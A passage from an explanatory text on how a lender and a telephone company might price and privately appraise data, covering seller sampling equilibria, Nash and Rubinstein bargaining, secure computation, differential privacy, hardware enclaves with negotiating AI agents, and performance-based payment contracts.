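Their second theorem gives the opposite result for markets with many sellers. If the quality gap and the other conditions stay fixed, then once there are enough sellers, every seller offers the maximum, and no other outcome is stable. A seller that holds back can't look as good as a rival with a full sample and a lucky result. With enough rivals, at least one will almost certainly have both a convincing sample and a low cost, so the chance that a lone holdout wins shrinks exponentially as sellers are added. The profit from giving full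 samples also shrinks, but at worst roughly as the inverse square of the number of sellers, so offering a full sample eventually becomes more profitable than holding back.

Neither theorem specifies how many sellers are enough. The researchers simulated markets with two to ten sellers in which 60% of data were good and the maximum sample was five records. They varied the standard deviation of poor data from 2 to 300 times that of good data. With ten sellers, everybody offering five records was the only equilibrium they found at any ratio. With two to nine sellers, everybody offered two records at some ratios. With five sellers and a ratio between 140 and 250, the market could settle on either two records or none. They looked only for equilibria in which all sellers do the same thing, and in some cases they found none.

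Data with a standard deviation 140 times as large are close to useless. At small gaps, such as the twofold gap in the lender's example, the simulated sellers gave full samples. So a telephone company with several rivals should usually expect to offer samples, and a lender that has found several suppliers can reasonably ask for them. A company with no rivals does not face this pressure.

### Demonstrations when neither side knows the value

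Often the telephone company is as unsure as the lender of what its data is worth. It can still offer a demonstration, such as presenting results on some of its records, but those results may not be flattering. In *Bargaining over Data*, Ray, Menon and Mookerjee (2020) studied when such a seller benefits from a demonstration. They used a version of Nash bargaining, a standard model of how two sides divide the gain from a deal.

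They find that a demonstration can help the seller even when the buyer isn't underestimating the data, if there is a moderately valuable *outside option*, something to fall back on when talks fail. In a small example, the records are equally likely to be worth $100,000 or $20,000 to the lender. Another firm would pay the telephone company $50,000 for exclusive use of them, whatever their quality. The lender also wants exclusive use, and the two sides split evenly any gain over the other firm's offer.

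Without a demonstration, the records are worth $60,000 to the lender on average, and the telephone company sells them for $55,000. If a demonstration reveals their value to both sides, good records sell to the lender for $75,000 and poor ones to the other firm for $50,000, so the company earns $62,500 on average. The company gains $7,500 from the demonstration because it can sell the records to whichever firm values them more.

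A demonstration helps the company only if its outside option is moderate. If no other firm wanted the records, the company would earn $30,000 on average with or without a demonstration. If another firm offered $100,000, the company would have no reason to deal with the lender.

A demonstration also helps when the lender underestimates the data. If it thinks the data are worth $40,000 on average and the telephone company can get $50,000 elsewhere, the two can't agree. If a demonstration corrects the estimate to $60,000, they can. Ray and colleagues find that demonstrations can make deals possible in this way. Once a deal is possible, the seller may also benefit from showing more to reduce the remaining uncertainty. If demonstrations are expensive, it can give a partial one. By the same reasoning, a seller will lose money by correcting a buyer's overestimate, so the buyer should insist on a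 trial.

### Samples the buyer can keep

A demonstration on the telephone company's own computers reveals little of its data, but if the company sends the lender a file, the lender can keep using it. Chen, Li and Xu (2022), in *Selling Data To a Machine Learner*, study this second kind of sample. In their setting, the seller has the data, the buyer has the model, and neither knows how well the data and model will work together. They propose a sale in two steps.

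1. **Costly signaling.** The seller gives the buyer part of the data for nothing. The buyer trains its model on that part, and both sides see the resulting accuracy and revise their estimates of the quality.
2. **Pricing.** The seller names a price for the rest, based on that accuracy and on how much it has already given away.

The seller can work out the accuracy of the buyer's model from its predictions on test data, without seeing the model itself. In the second step, the buyer will pay at most the value it expects from a model trained on all the data, minus the value of the model it already has.

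Chen and colleagues find that offering no sample is often best. They prove this for any buyer who values a model at the buyer's own rate multiplied by some measure of the model's performance. This includes the lender in the running example, which values every point of improvement equally.

Suppose the phone records are equally likely to improve the lender's model by six points or not at all, and the lender will pay $20,000 per point. The telephone company can sell the records unseen for $60,000. Suppose it instead gives away a sample large enough to show which case is true, and in the good case the sample alone improves the model by one point. The lender will then pay $100,000 for the rest in the good case and nothing in the bad case. The company earns $50,000 on average, which is less than it would get from selling the records unseen by $10,000, the average value of the sample.

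Keeping the rate secret doesn't change the result. The company's best price rises and falls in proportion to the expected gain, so on average good news adds as much to its revenue as bad news takes away, and the only net effect is the cost of the sample. This assumes the lender cares about average profit, as in the earlier examples. If the lender fears a loss and would pay less than $60,000 for untested records, a sample may earn back its cost.

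Offering a sample can also earn the seller more when lenders differ in how much they can make from good data. For example, a large lender might make $100,000 from good records and $20,000 from poor ones, while a small lender would make $20,000 from either. The telephone company can't tell which lender it faces, and thinks both kinds of lender and both kinds of record are equally likely. If it sells the records unseen, its best price is $60,000, which only the large lender will pay, and it earns $30,000 on average. If a sample reveals the quality, it can ask $100,000 for good records, which only the large lender will pay, and $20,000 for poor ones, which either will pay. It then earns $35,000 on average. The company gains from offering the sample as long as neither lender can do much with the sample alone.

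Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that a free sample is promising if more data reliably improve the model, and if a weak model is worth almost nothing while a strong one is worth a great deal. In their example, a model trained on 5% of the data reaches only 30% accuracy. No company would use it, but its accuracy gives the buyer some information about the full dataset.

The results for selling features are less helpful. The seller has to decide which columns to reveal, and the number of choices doubles with each column. A telephone company with just payment history and location can compare all its options. But Chen and colleagues prove that even guaranteeing about 73% of the best possible revenue is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of columns grows. Repeatedly adding the column that raises revenue most can do arbitrarily badly. Selling everything unseen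 guarantees at least 1/k of the best revenue when there are k kinds of buyer, so at least half with two kinds of lender.

The two sides may also start with different estimates of the quality. If they disagree about the probability of each quality level by no more than 5%, the seller can still earn the best possible revenue minus at most about 20% of the highest value any buyer could have. That guarantee is loose, and it doesn't cover the earlier example, where one firm put the chance of clean records at 80% and the other at 30%.

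### When the buyer is a competitor

A telephone company that also makes loans has another reason to hold back, because each record it sells improves a rival's predictions. *Data Evaluation*, by Zheng, Tian and Li (accepted by *Management Science*), models two firms that sell competing products and must decide how much to produce before they know demand. One firm has data that help forecast demand and can sell them to the other. The data are worth more if demand varies a lot, and only the seller knows whether it does.

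If the buyer also knew how good the data was, the seller would sell all of it and give no samples. When the buyer doesn't know, a seller with poor data will imitate one with good data. The seller with good data can prevent this by selling only part of its data, small enough that a seller with poor data earns at least as much by selling everything at the lower price as by imitating. A seller with good data loses less by holding some back, because it keeps more of its forecasting advantage over the buyer. That advantage is most valuable when demand is hard to predict.

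The sacrifice can be large. In one numerical check, Zheng and colleagues make demand twice as variable in the good case as in the poor one. With their values and independent forecast errors, their formulas imply that a good seller sells only about 19% of its data and receives about 15% less for that part than a poor seller gets for all of its data.

A good seller can also identify itself with free samples, but it has to give away a lot, about 48% of its data in the same case. It then sells the rest for the price a poor seller charges for a full set. The buyer ends up with all the data, and consumers benefit, but the good seller makes less profit than it would by selling only a small part of its data. If it can choose both how much to give away and how much to sell, it offers no sample. A marketplace that takes a commission prefers samples because more money changes hands. Zheng and colleagues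 say that in practice, too, platforms encourage samples and sellers resist them.

The third possibility is for good and poor sellers to make identical offers, so that the buyer can't tell them apart and pays an average price for both. The good seller gets less than its data are worth, but it no longer has to hold data back or give them away. According to *Data Evaluation*, this can be more profitable for both kinds of seller when the share of poor sellers is low enough, which in the numerical case means up to about three-quarters.

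That result depends on how the buyer interprets an unexpected offer. A good seller could offer slightly less than the common amount, choosing an amount that a poor seller would never choose. If the buyer works this out, it will recognize the good seller and pay more, and the common offer will not last. The researchers' online supplement confirms that the guessing outcome fails this test, known in game theory as the *intuitive criterion*, while the outcomes that identify the good seller pass it. A telephone company should therefore not count on a sophisticated lender remaining unable to tell whether its data is good.

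The argument for selling only part of the data depends on the two firms being competitors. If their products complement each other, as when a lender finances the phones that a telephone company sells, the company gains from the lender's better forecasts. Holding data back is then too costly to work as a signal. Free samples can still identify a good seller, but in the model a good seller always prefers to sell all its data at the average price.

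### Predicting the gain from a deposit of data

The lender can judge the quality of the records by checking ten payment dates, but it still doesn't know whether clean records would improve its model. To find out, both firms can contribute a *data deposit*, a small random share of their records for a joint trial. The telephone company provides its columns for a few thousand shared customers, and the lender provides its columns and the labels. They train one model with the phone records and one without, compare the two on borrowers that neither model has seen, and use the difference to estimate the gain from the full data.

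The deposit should contain every column for some of the customers. A deposit of one column for every customer could hide the value of features that are useful only together, such as the amount billed and the amount paid. As with any trial, both firms should see the result.

The hardest part is estimating the gain from the full dataset. Suppose the firms have 16,000 borrowers in common, and the phone records improve the model by 3% when the firms train on 1,000 borrowers and by 4% when they train on 2,000. These measurements are consistent with every doubling adding another point, for a full gain of 7%, worth $140,000 to the lender. They are equally consistent with every doubling adding half as much as the one before, for a full gain of just under 4.9%, worth $97,500.

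A small trial can also systematically overstate or understate the gain from the full data. The lender's own model is weaker when it trains on only 1,000 borrowers, so some of the improvement from adding phone records may come from correcting mistakes that more borrowers would have corrected anyway. The full gain is then smaller than the trial suggests. But if the records contain a pattern that a model can learn only from many examples, the trial will miss it and the full gain will be larger. Defaults may also be too rare to learn from. At a default rate of 1%, a deposit of 1,000 borrowers contains about ten who defaulted.

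Chen and colleagues avoid these difficulties by assuming that both sides already know how accuracy on a sample of any size depends on the quality of the data. Two firms that have made many similar deals may have a rough idea of this, but two that have just met don't. Chen and colleagues also note that extra data could make the model worse, in which case a sample would be a poor guide to quality.

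Chance adds a further error. If the two models disagree about one borrower in ten, a test on 100 borrowers will typically misstate the difference in their accuracy by about three percentage points, while payment history improves accuracy by only four. Testing on 1,000 borrowers reduces the typical error to one point.

If the telephone company asks $90,000, the lender should buy on either curve, and a larger trial would waste money. If it asks $110,000, whether the lender should buy depends on which curve is used. Doubling the deposit to 4,000 borrowers would help a little, since one curve then predicts a gain of 5% and the other 4.5%. But that is a difference of only 0.4 percentage points in accuracy, and the firms would need more than 6,000 test borrowers just to reduce the typical error to the same size. Together with the 4,000 used for training, that is well over half of the borrowers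 they share.

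## Measuring the value without revealing the data

The lender and the telephone company have a reason to keep a joint trial small, because each might copy the other's records. A private appraisal removes this reason by hiding each firm's data from the other. The firms can then use all 16,000 borrowers they have in common, instead of guessing how a gain measured on 2,000 of them would grow.

The procedure has four steps.

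1. **Agree on the measurement.** The firms choose a type of model, a set of test borrowers and a metric. They might train a logistic regression (a simple weighted score) on 12,000 borrowers and measure its accuracy on the other 4,000.
2. **Fix the data.** Each firm commits to the records it will use, so that it can't swap them later.
3. **Calculate the gain jointly.** The firms train one model with the phone records and one without, then compare the two on the test borrowers. They do all of this on disguised numbers.
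4. **Release the result and nothing else.** Both firms learn the gain, and they delete the trained model and all the intermediate figures.

The firms should release only the relative gain, not the two accuracies used to calculate it. The telephone company can't infer from a gain of 6% that the lender's own model has an accuracy of 0.80.

The parties should also choose the metric carefully, because they can't inspect the model afterwards to see what went wrong. If only 1% of borrowers default, a model that approves everybody is 99% accurate. Phone records that identified half of the defaulters would raise accuracy by at most half a percentage point, but they might save the lender a lot of money, which a metric based on profit would show.

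### Calculating with numbers that nobody can read

The disguise in step 3 usually relies on *secret sharing*, which splits a number into random-looking pieces. Suppose a customer has made 7 late phone payments and 5 late loan payments. The firms want to add the two numbers without disclosing either. They keep only the last two digits of every result, so 107 counts as 7.

The telephone company picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 83, and keeps it. It sends the lender 24, because 83 + 24 = 107, which counts as 7. The lender learns nothing from the 24, since every number from 0 to 99 was equally likely to arrive whatever the customer's record. The lender splits its 5 in the same way, keeping 44 and sending 61. Each firm then adds the two pieces it holds. The telephone company gets 83 + 61 = 144, which counts as 44, and the lender gets 24 + 44 = 68. The two sums add to 112, which counts as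 12, the correct total.

If the firms revealed that total, the lender could subtract its own 5 and learn the customer's phone record. In an appraisal, they leave the total in pieces, keep calculating with those, and combine pieces only to reveal the final gain.

Multiplication needs help from some random numbers prepared beforehand. Suppose the firms hold pieces of a = 20, b = 31 and their product c = 620, and neither firm knows any of the three. To multiply x = 7 by y = 5, they reveal only the differences e = a − x = 13 and f = b − y = 26, which are safe to reveal because a and b are random. Each firm can then work out its piece of the answer from

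xy = c − e·b − f·a + e·f = 620 − 403 − 520 + 338 = 35

Additions and multiplications are enough for any calculation, including training a model, although some simple steps, such as finding the larger of two numbers, take many of them. Cryptographers call the general method *secure multi-party computation*. Several parties calculate a result from their private inputs and learn nothing except that result.

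The simplest protocols assume that both firms follow the instructions, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a seller could exploit this assumption. At the end of the appraisal, each firm holds one of two numbers that add up to the gain. If the telephone company adds 3 to its number, a gain of 6 becomes 9, and the lender can't tell.

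A *maliciously secure* protocol detects this kind of cheating. For every number x, the firms hold pieces of both x and a check value αx, where α is a multiplier that neither firm knows. To add 3 to the gain undetected, the telephone company would also have to add 3α to the check value. It could only guess α, which the protocol draws from such a large range that a guess almost never succeeds.

### Measuring before or after the price

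Peng and colleagues also study how an appraisal changes a deal in which the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They first suppose that both sides learn the result before the seller names its price. The seller then earns more than it would have without the appraisal if the data turn out better than expected, while the buyer does better if the data turn out worse, because the seller asks for less or the buyer turns down a bad purchase.

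For example, suppose the phone records are equally likely to add six points or none. The telephone company thinks the lender's utility rate could be anything from zero to $30,000 per point. Its best price is $15,000 for each point it expects, so it asks $45,000 for untested records. The lender, whose rate is $20,000, accepts. It gains $75,000 if the records are good and loses $45,000 if they are useless, an average profit of $15,000.

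With an appraisal, the telephone company asks $90,000 for good records, and the lender gains $30,000. If the records are useless, there is no deal. The appraisal protects the lender from a loss, but on average the lender still gains $15,000 and the telephone company still earns $45,000. As with free samples, good and bad news cancel out when every point is worth the same to the buyer. An appraisal is therefore useful for dealing with obstacles that this example leaves out: fear of a loss, disagreement about the odds, and the cost of supplying useless records.

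The proofs of Peng and colleagues assume that both sides start with the same beliefs about the gain, and that the seller knows how the buyer values data, apart from one private number such as the utility rate. They also assume that demand falls with price in a regular way, as it does under common distributions. The proof that the buyer benefits needs a further technical condition, roughly that bad news about the data makes buyers more sensitive to price throughout the range.

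They also assume that the buyer supplies honest test data. A lender could scramble its labels to make the phone records look useless and so lower the price. Peng and colleagues leave this problem open, though they point out that the buyer can't predict how far the price will fall, and that a price below the seller's reserve price would end the deal.

If the telephone company names its price before the appraisal, the lender has nothing to gain from spoiling the test, because it uses the result only to decide whether to buy. But at a price of $45,000, the lender would buy good records and decline useless ones, which would raise its average profit to $37,500 and halve the telephone company's average revenue to $22,500. A telephone company that agrees to an appraisal should insist on seeing the result before it names a price, or set a price that assumes the data are good.

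### The cost of training in secret

Some questions about the data can be answered without training a model. In one example from Peng and colleagues, a bank asks how many of its loan applicants have a score above some threshold in a credit agency's files. Their protocol took about two and a half minutes to answer this kind of question on 65,536 records, and the strictest check on the seller's input added about 41 minutes. From the count, a lender can learn how many good applicants the agency could identify, but not how many of them the lender would have recognized anyway, so the count is a poor substitute for the gain.

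Measuring the gain means training a model on disguised numbers. Peng and colleagues timed training and testing for the combinations of three sellers' data. A logistic regression took 43 minutes on 65,536 records, a neural network almost eight hours and a decision tree about 35 hours. The lender needs far fewer training runs, so appraising the data with a simple model looks practical. But these times come from a protocol for four parties that is safe only if most of them are honest. A lender and a telephone company on their own would need a slower protocol, or other firms to join them.

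For larger models, full training in secret is out of reach. According to Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SecDVA*, even a network with four layers needs more than three and a half hours, under a protocol that offers no protection against cheating. They avoid training by estimating where it would lead. For small changes in a model's parameters θ, its output on an input x follows almost a straight line:

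f(x; θ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ) + J(x)·Δθ

Here J(x) lists how much the output changes when each parameter changes slightly. With this approximation, finding the change Δθ that best fits a dataset becomes a linear algebra problem with a direct solution, which avoids adjusting the model over thousands of steps.

Wang and colleagues calculate this change twice, once for the seller's data (Δθ_D) and once for the buyer's test data (Δθ_T). They then measure how far the seller's data would push the model in the direction the buyer needs:

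share = (Δθ_D · Δθ_T) / |Δθ_T|²

Suppose a model has two parameters, the buyer's data call for a change of (3, 4), and the seller's data would produce a change of (5, 0). The share is 15/25, so the seller's data would take the model 60% of the way.

The direct solution compares every pair of records, which for 10,000 records means about 50 million comparisons. The researchers compare records only within batches of 32 and use a random 1% of the records as landmarks to correct for the links between batches. That works out to a little over a million comparisons.

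*SecDVA* tested its method without encryption on 18 image-recognition tasks. For each task, it compared the method's estimates for five or six datasets with a reference value derived from a measure of how well one task transfers to another. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it was higher than that of all five rival methods on 11 of the 18 tasks. Each rival had a negative correlation on at least one task, meaning it tended to rank the datasets backwards. On one typical task, *SecDVA* took 207 seconds, while the most accurate rival took 3,099. These are good results, but the reference value is itself an estimate, not a measured improvement in accuracy.

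The encrypted version took 8,572 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours, to calculate the change in parameters for a batch of data. It used ViT-Tiny, the smallest of the four image models tested, and calculated changes only for the last attention layer. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as a large transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Without encryption, the largest of the four models took 33 times as long as ViT-Tiny. If encrypted runs grew in proportion, that model would need more than three days.

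The run also sent 6,674 gigabytes between the parties. The researchers simulated a local network that carries 10 gigabits per second. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer would take almost 15 hours. A third party, such as the trading platform, has to prepare the random numbers, and the protocol is secure only if that party doesn't collude with the buyer or the seller.

*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) saves time by scoring the data without measuring or estimating a gain. The seller picks a small set of representative records, 50 in the timed runs, and the buyer's existing model makes predictions for them. The score combines three quantities.

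- *Loss* is how wrong the predictions are. A model may have more to learn from records that it gets wrong.
- *Uncertainty* is how undecided the model is between the possible answers.
- *Diversity* is how much the records differ from one another.

To speed up the predictions, the buyer can train a smaller copy of its model and cut it into three blocks. The two sides run the first block together using secure computation. The seller receives the middle block and runs it without secure computation, and the buyer runs the last. Each side can check a random sample of the other's work with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs.

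The advertised time of under 15 minutes covers only the part of the protocol that has to wait for the actual data. That part took 45 seconds to 14.6 minutes, and the total with preparation was 13 to 56 minutes. The secure steps sent about 380 gigabytes to 1.6 terabytes. In the slowest test, the smaller copy had 1.7 million parameters and an accuracy of 5%, half the original model's. Its scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the original model's, compared with about 0.85 or more in the other two tests.

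In simulated purchases, a buyer that followed the scores improved its model faster than one that bought at random. On one dataset, it improved its model about as fast as a buyer that used an established selection method. The scores can therefore help a buyer decide which of several datasets to buy first. They are much less useful for setting a price, because a high score doesn't correspond to a specific amount of improvement in the model.

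*SecDVA* and *PrivaDE* would both need changes to fit the lender's problem. Both value extra labeled examples, while the telephone company offers new features and has no labels. *PrivaDE* also needs a model that already accepts the seller's features as inputs, and the lender won't have one until it has trained with the telephone company. The design of Peng and colleagues is more flexible because it works with any calculation on the two sides' data. For now, the lender's most realistic choice is to train a simple model by secure computation, though a more complex one might gain more from the new features.

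### What the result gives away

Secure computation hides everything except the result, but the result can itself reveal private data. Suppose the lender asks how many of its applicants have unpaid phone bills and submits a list with one name on it. The count shows whether that person has unpaid bills. The lender could learn the same thing less obviously by submitting a long list, then the same list without that name, and comparing the two counts.

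*Differential privacy* limits how much a result can reveal about any one record. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one record never makes any outcome more than e^ε times as likely:

Pr(outcome with dataset D) ≤ e^ε × Pr(outcome with dataset D′)

If D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one record, then at ε = 0.1 no outcome is more than about 10.5% more likely with one than with the other. For a count, adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, here 10 people, is enough to achieve this. That noise obscures the answer about a single applicant but hardly affects a count of several thousand.

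Protecting a performance gain is harder. Replacing one test borrower changes the number of correct predictions by at most one, so a little noise can mask the change. An error of 10 in 4,000 predictions would shift the measured accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. But replacing a borrower in the training data can change the model, and therefore many predictions. The firms would need more noise or a training method that limits the influence of each record.

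The lender learns something useful even from a well-protected result. If it learns that payment history adds five points and location only two, it knows what to ask other telephone companies for. A telephone company could therefore limit the number of bundles it will test, or charge for each test.

The firms also have to decide who adds the noise. Haghifam, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Should We Combine Our Data?* that this choice can matter a great deal. They consider two parties that each hold labeled records, such as a screening clinic and a diagnostic center, and want to know whether a single classifier could fit both sets. It might not if, for instance, the parties have labeled similar cases differently.

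The test must return "match" if some classifier of an agreed type makes no mistakes on the combined records, and "far" if every such classifier makes at least t mistakes. It must be right at least 90% of the time in both cases, and it may return either answer in between. A smaller t makes the test more precise. A trusted third party could count the mistakes, add noise and achieve a t of around 1/ε, however many features the records have.

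Without a third party, every message between the two has to be differentially private as well. For classifiers that compare one feature with a cut-off, Haghifam and colleagues show that t must then be at least of the order of (log log m)/ε, where m is the number of possible values. This is a mild penalty, since log log m is below 5 even for a million values. For classifiers that add up d weighted features, like a credit score, some sets of possible records require at least the order of

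t ≈ d log(m/d) / ε

so the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the number of features. Their best protocol needs a t that grows roughly with d³, so the true cost may be higher than this minimum.

The proof for a single feature shows why some error is unavoidable. Each party has a secret number and fills t of its records with it. One cut-off fits all the records only if the first party's number is smaller than the second's, so both parties learn from a successful test which number is larger. Any exchange of messages that determines this must reveal a minimum amount of information about the two numbers. Differential privacy allows the messages to reveal only about ε for each record that depends on a secret, or εt in total, so the test can succeed only if t is large enough. With d features, the secrets are longer lists of numbers, and the parties have to reveal more.

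More data don't reduce this minimum, but it matters less in a larger dataset. If t were 2,000 mistakes, that would be 20% of 10,000 records but only 0.2% of a million.

The limit also applies only to parties that want protection against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Haghifam and colleagues note that if the parties accept the usual cryptographic assumptions, secure computation can replace the trusted third party, and t then falls back to around 1/ε. The lender and the telephone company could use secure computation in the same way, adding the noise inside the protocol before they reveal the gain.

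The two parties in that test hold the same features for separate sets of records, and the test shows only whether their labels are compatible. A "match" doesn't mean either would gain from the other's data. The telephone company has different features for the same people and no labels that could conflict with the lender's, so the proof doesn't establish how much error a private measurement of the gain from its data must have.

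### A sealed inspector

The firms could instead put their data in a *hardware enclave*, or trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs a program while hiding its data even from the machine's owner. The firms agree on a program, send it their encrypted data and receive only its final output. Because the program works with ordinary numbers inside the enclave, it can train a model without the enormous overhead of secret sharing.

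In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose using enclaves for negotiation as well. Their example is an inventor who needs an investor but fears the investor will take the idea without paying. Each side sends an AI agent into the enclave. The seller's agent reveals the invention, the buyer's agent evaluates it, and the two negotiate a price. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either refuses, the enclave deletes everything.

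In their model, the agents divide the gain from trade equally by Nash bargaining, which Ray and colleagues adapted for demonstrations. The inventor in the model knows what the invention is worth, but the telephone company doesn't know what its records are worth to the lender. The company's agent and the lender's agent would therefore have to train a model inside the enclave before bargaining.

Enclaves aren't perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing a secret among several of them, run by different providers, in such a way that k providers would have to collude to read it. Suppose each provider's break-in has a probability p of leaving evidence, and each loses an amount C if any of them leaves some. They would share the secret's value equally, so collusion doesn't pay as long as that value is no more than

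Φ = kC × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k

The inequality just before this formula in *NDAI* uses p^k as the chance of detection, which would give a different threshold. The formula follows if that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 10% and C = $100,000, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to about $11,100. The threshold rises to about $111,500 if three providers would have to collude, and to about $209,700 if four would. A secret worth more than the threshold can still be revealed in part. If three would have to collude, the telephone company could load payment history, worth $100,000 to the lender, and leave out location. But the thieves could also sell the records to other lenders, so the firms should compare the threshold with what all possible buyers would pay.

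AI agents also make mistakes. Stephenson and colleagues recommend a budget for the buyer's agent and a minimum acceptable price for the seller's, and find that these two limits preserve most of the gains from trade even when agents often make errors. If the lender sets a budget of $90,000, its agent can't pay more than that, however badly it misjudges the records. The limits don't help when an agent wrongly decides that good records are worthless, because the deal then fails.

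The idea of an inspector that forgets comes from *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman et al., 2024), which describes a simulated market. Language-model agents read the information on offer, decide whether to buy it for their owners, and keep no memory of what they decline. In the experiments, agents produced better results when they could inspect information before buying it, but the models also showed biases that led them to make irrational purchases.

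Forgetting protects the seller, but it can hide value from the buyer. An agent that inspects one item may lack the information that would make the item useful. Suppose one company sells records of the amounts billed and another sells records of the amounts paid. An agent that examines and forgets each in turn will decline both and never find the unpaid debts. To avoid this, the buyer could load its own data and several sellers' offers into one enclave, and let the agent forget only after it has tested them together.

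### Choosing a method

The methods differ in whom the firms have to trust, what they cost and what they reveal.

| Method | Whom the firms must trust | Time and cost | What gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure computation with a simple model (Peng and colleagues) | A majority of four parties, in the timed version; the buyer, to supply honest test data | Minutes to hours | The gain |
| Linear approximation (Wang and colleagues) | A platform that doesn't collude with either side | Nearly two and a half hours and 6.7 terabytes for a small transformer | The estimated value |
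| Scoring a few records (Wong and colleagues) | Authorities that certify the data and the model beforehand | 13 to 56 minutes in total | The score, part of the model and some intermediate values |
| Enclave with AI agents (Stephenson and colleagues) | The chip maker and the enclave providers | Close to ordinary computing, plus special hardware | The outcome of the talks, and anything a successful attack extracts |

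Stephenson and colleagues consider enclaves relatively cheap, but Wang and colleagues object that enclaves need expensive dedicated hardware and face a growing number of attacks. Peng and colleagues also cite attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as a program's timing. The telephone company has a legal duty to protect its customer records, so a single successful attack could cost it far more than the sale brings in.

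Whichever method the firms choose has to cost less than they expect to gain from it. Suppose again that the phone records are equally likely to add six points or none, and that the telephone company won't accept less than $70,000. The lender wouldn't pay that much for untested records, which are worth $60,000 to it on average. An appraisal would make a deal possible half of the time. If supplying the records costs nothing, each such deal is worth $120,000 to the two firms together, so they could spend up to $60,000 on the appraisal. For a lender a tenth of the size, with the telephone company's minimum reduced in proportion, the limit would be $6,000, which might not cover the legal fees.

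## Choosing what the payment depends on

When an appraisal would cost more than it could save, the lender and the telephone company can sign a contract before they know the gain and make the payment depend on it. They could also agree on a fixed price, split the lender's extra profit, or set a fee for each applicant the lender looks up. The choice determines who loses money if the records turn out to be useless. It also affects which telephone companies want to sell and how much effort the lender puts into using the records.

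### Agreeing on a fixed price

Suppose again that the records are equally likely to add six points or none, and that supplying them costs the telephone company nothing. They are worth $60,000 to the lender on average, so any price between zero and $60,000 leaves both firms better off on average. Economists often pick one with the *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950. Fideres' *Inside consumer data market*, a consultancy's account of how firms price consumer data, uses the same method. The solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, each measured against having no deal. If V is the expected value to the buyer and c is the least the seller would accept, the price P maximizes

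(V − P)(P − c)

The derivative is V + c − 2P, which is zero at

P = (V + c) / 2

Here the price is $30,000. If another firm had offered the telephone company $20,000 for the records, c would be $20,000 and the price would rise to $40,000.

Nash proved that choosing the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains is the only rule that meets four conditions. It leaves no possible gain unused, treats identical bargainers alike, and gives the same deal whatever units each side uses to measure its satisfaction. It also gives the same deal if the two sides rule out an option they would not have chosen anyway.

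Nash's solution leaves out the negotiation itself. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein analyzed a game in which two sides take turns to make offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. Let δ_L be the fraction of a deal's value that the lender keeps if the deal slips by one round, and δ_T the same fraction for the telephone company. Whoever makes an offer leaves the other side exactly what it could get by refusing and making its own offer a round later. If x is the telephone company's share when it makes the offer, and y is the lender's share when the lender does, then

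1 − x = δ_L × y and 1 − y = δ_T × x

x = (1 − δ_L) / (1 − δ_L × δ_T)

The other side accepts the first offer, because waiting wouldn't get it a better deal. Suppose the lender needs its new model before a busy season and loses 10% per round, while the telephone company loses 5%. If the telephone company makes the first offer, it gets 0.10/0.145, or 69%, which is about $41,400. If both lost 5%, the telephone company would get 51%, or about $30,800. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first shrinks, and the price between equally patient firms approaches Nash's $30,000.

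Both results assume that the two sides know everything in the formula, including each other's values and, in Rubinstein's game, each other's impatience, but the lender and the telephone company don't know all of this. If the lender could convince the telephone company that its own utility rate was $10,000 per point instead of $20,000, the records would seem to be worth $30,000 and the price would fall to $15,000. Both models also predict a deal whenever one is worthwhile, but Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that bargainers with secret values can't always reach a worthwhile deal.

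Mi, Han and Chen (2025), in *Multi-Party Data Pricing for Complex Data Trading Markets*, apply Rubinstein's bargaining game to groups of buyers and sellers. They score each dataset on how much it helps each buyer's model, using a test set that reflects the buyer's needs. They combine this score with the dataset's accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness in a "satisfaction index". The buyers then form an alliance and bargain with each seller. This is meant to protect a buyer who needs a category of data that only one seller has. That seller might otherwise charge so much that the joint purchase fails, especially if the other buyers don't need that category.

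Mi and colleagues report that their model corrects the price imbalance caused by such monopolies. But the model relies on buyers and sellers to provide their budgets and reserve prices, which the lender and the telephone company want to hide. Calculating the score also requires training models on the data before the bargaining starts. The method is therefore better suited to a platform that can already test the data than to two firms that have just met.

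### A floor, a rate and a cap

Cui and colleagues make the payment depend on the performance gain:

payment = min{max{P₀, P₀ + p × ΔG}, Pₕ}

P₀ is the *base payment*, which the buyer owes even if the features add nothing or make the model worse. The *payment rate*, p, is the extra amount the buyer owes for each unit of gain. Pₕ is the *highest payment*, the most the buyer can owe however well the features do.

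Suppose the lender and the telephone company agree on a base payment of $10,000, a rate of $8,000 per point and a cap of $58,000.

| Gain | Worth to the lender | Payment | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | $0 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |
| 2 points | $40,000 | $26,000 | $14,000 |
| 5 points | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 6 points | $120,000 | $58,000 | $62,000 |

Each point earns the lender $20,000 and costs it $8,000, so it needs P₀/(u − p) = 10,000/12,000, or about 0.83 points, to recover the base payment. The payment reaches the cap at (Pₕ − P₀)/p, which is six points. The lender would keep the full $20,000 from a seventh point.

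A low cap can hurt the buyer too. Cui and colleagues conclude that a seller should offer the bundle whose gain comes closest to the cap without exceeding it. If the lender had insisted on a cap of $50,000, the telephone company would have earned that much from payment history alone, so it would have had no reason to add location, which is worth another $20,000 to the lender.

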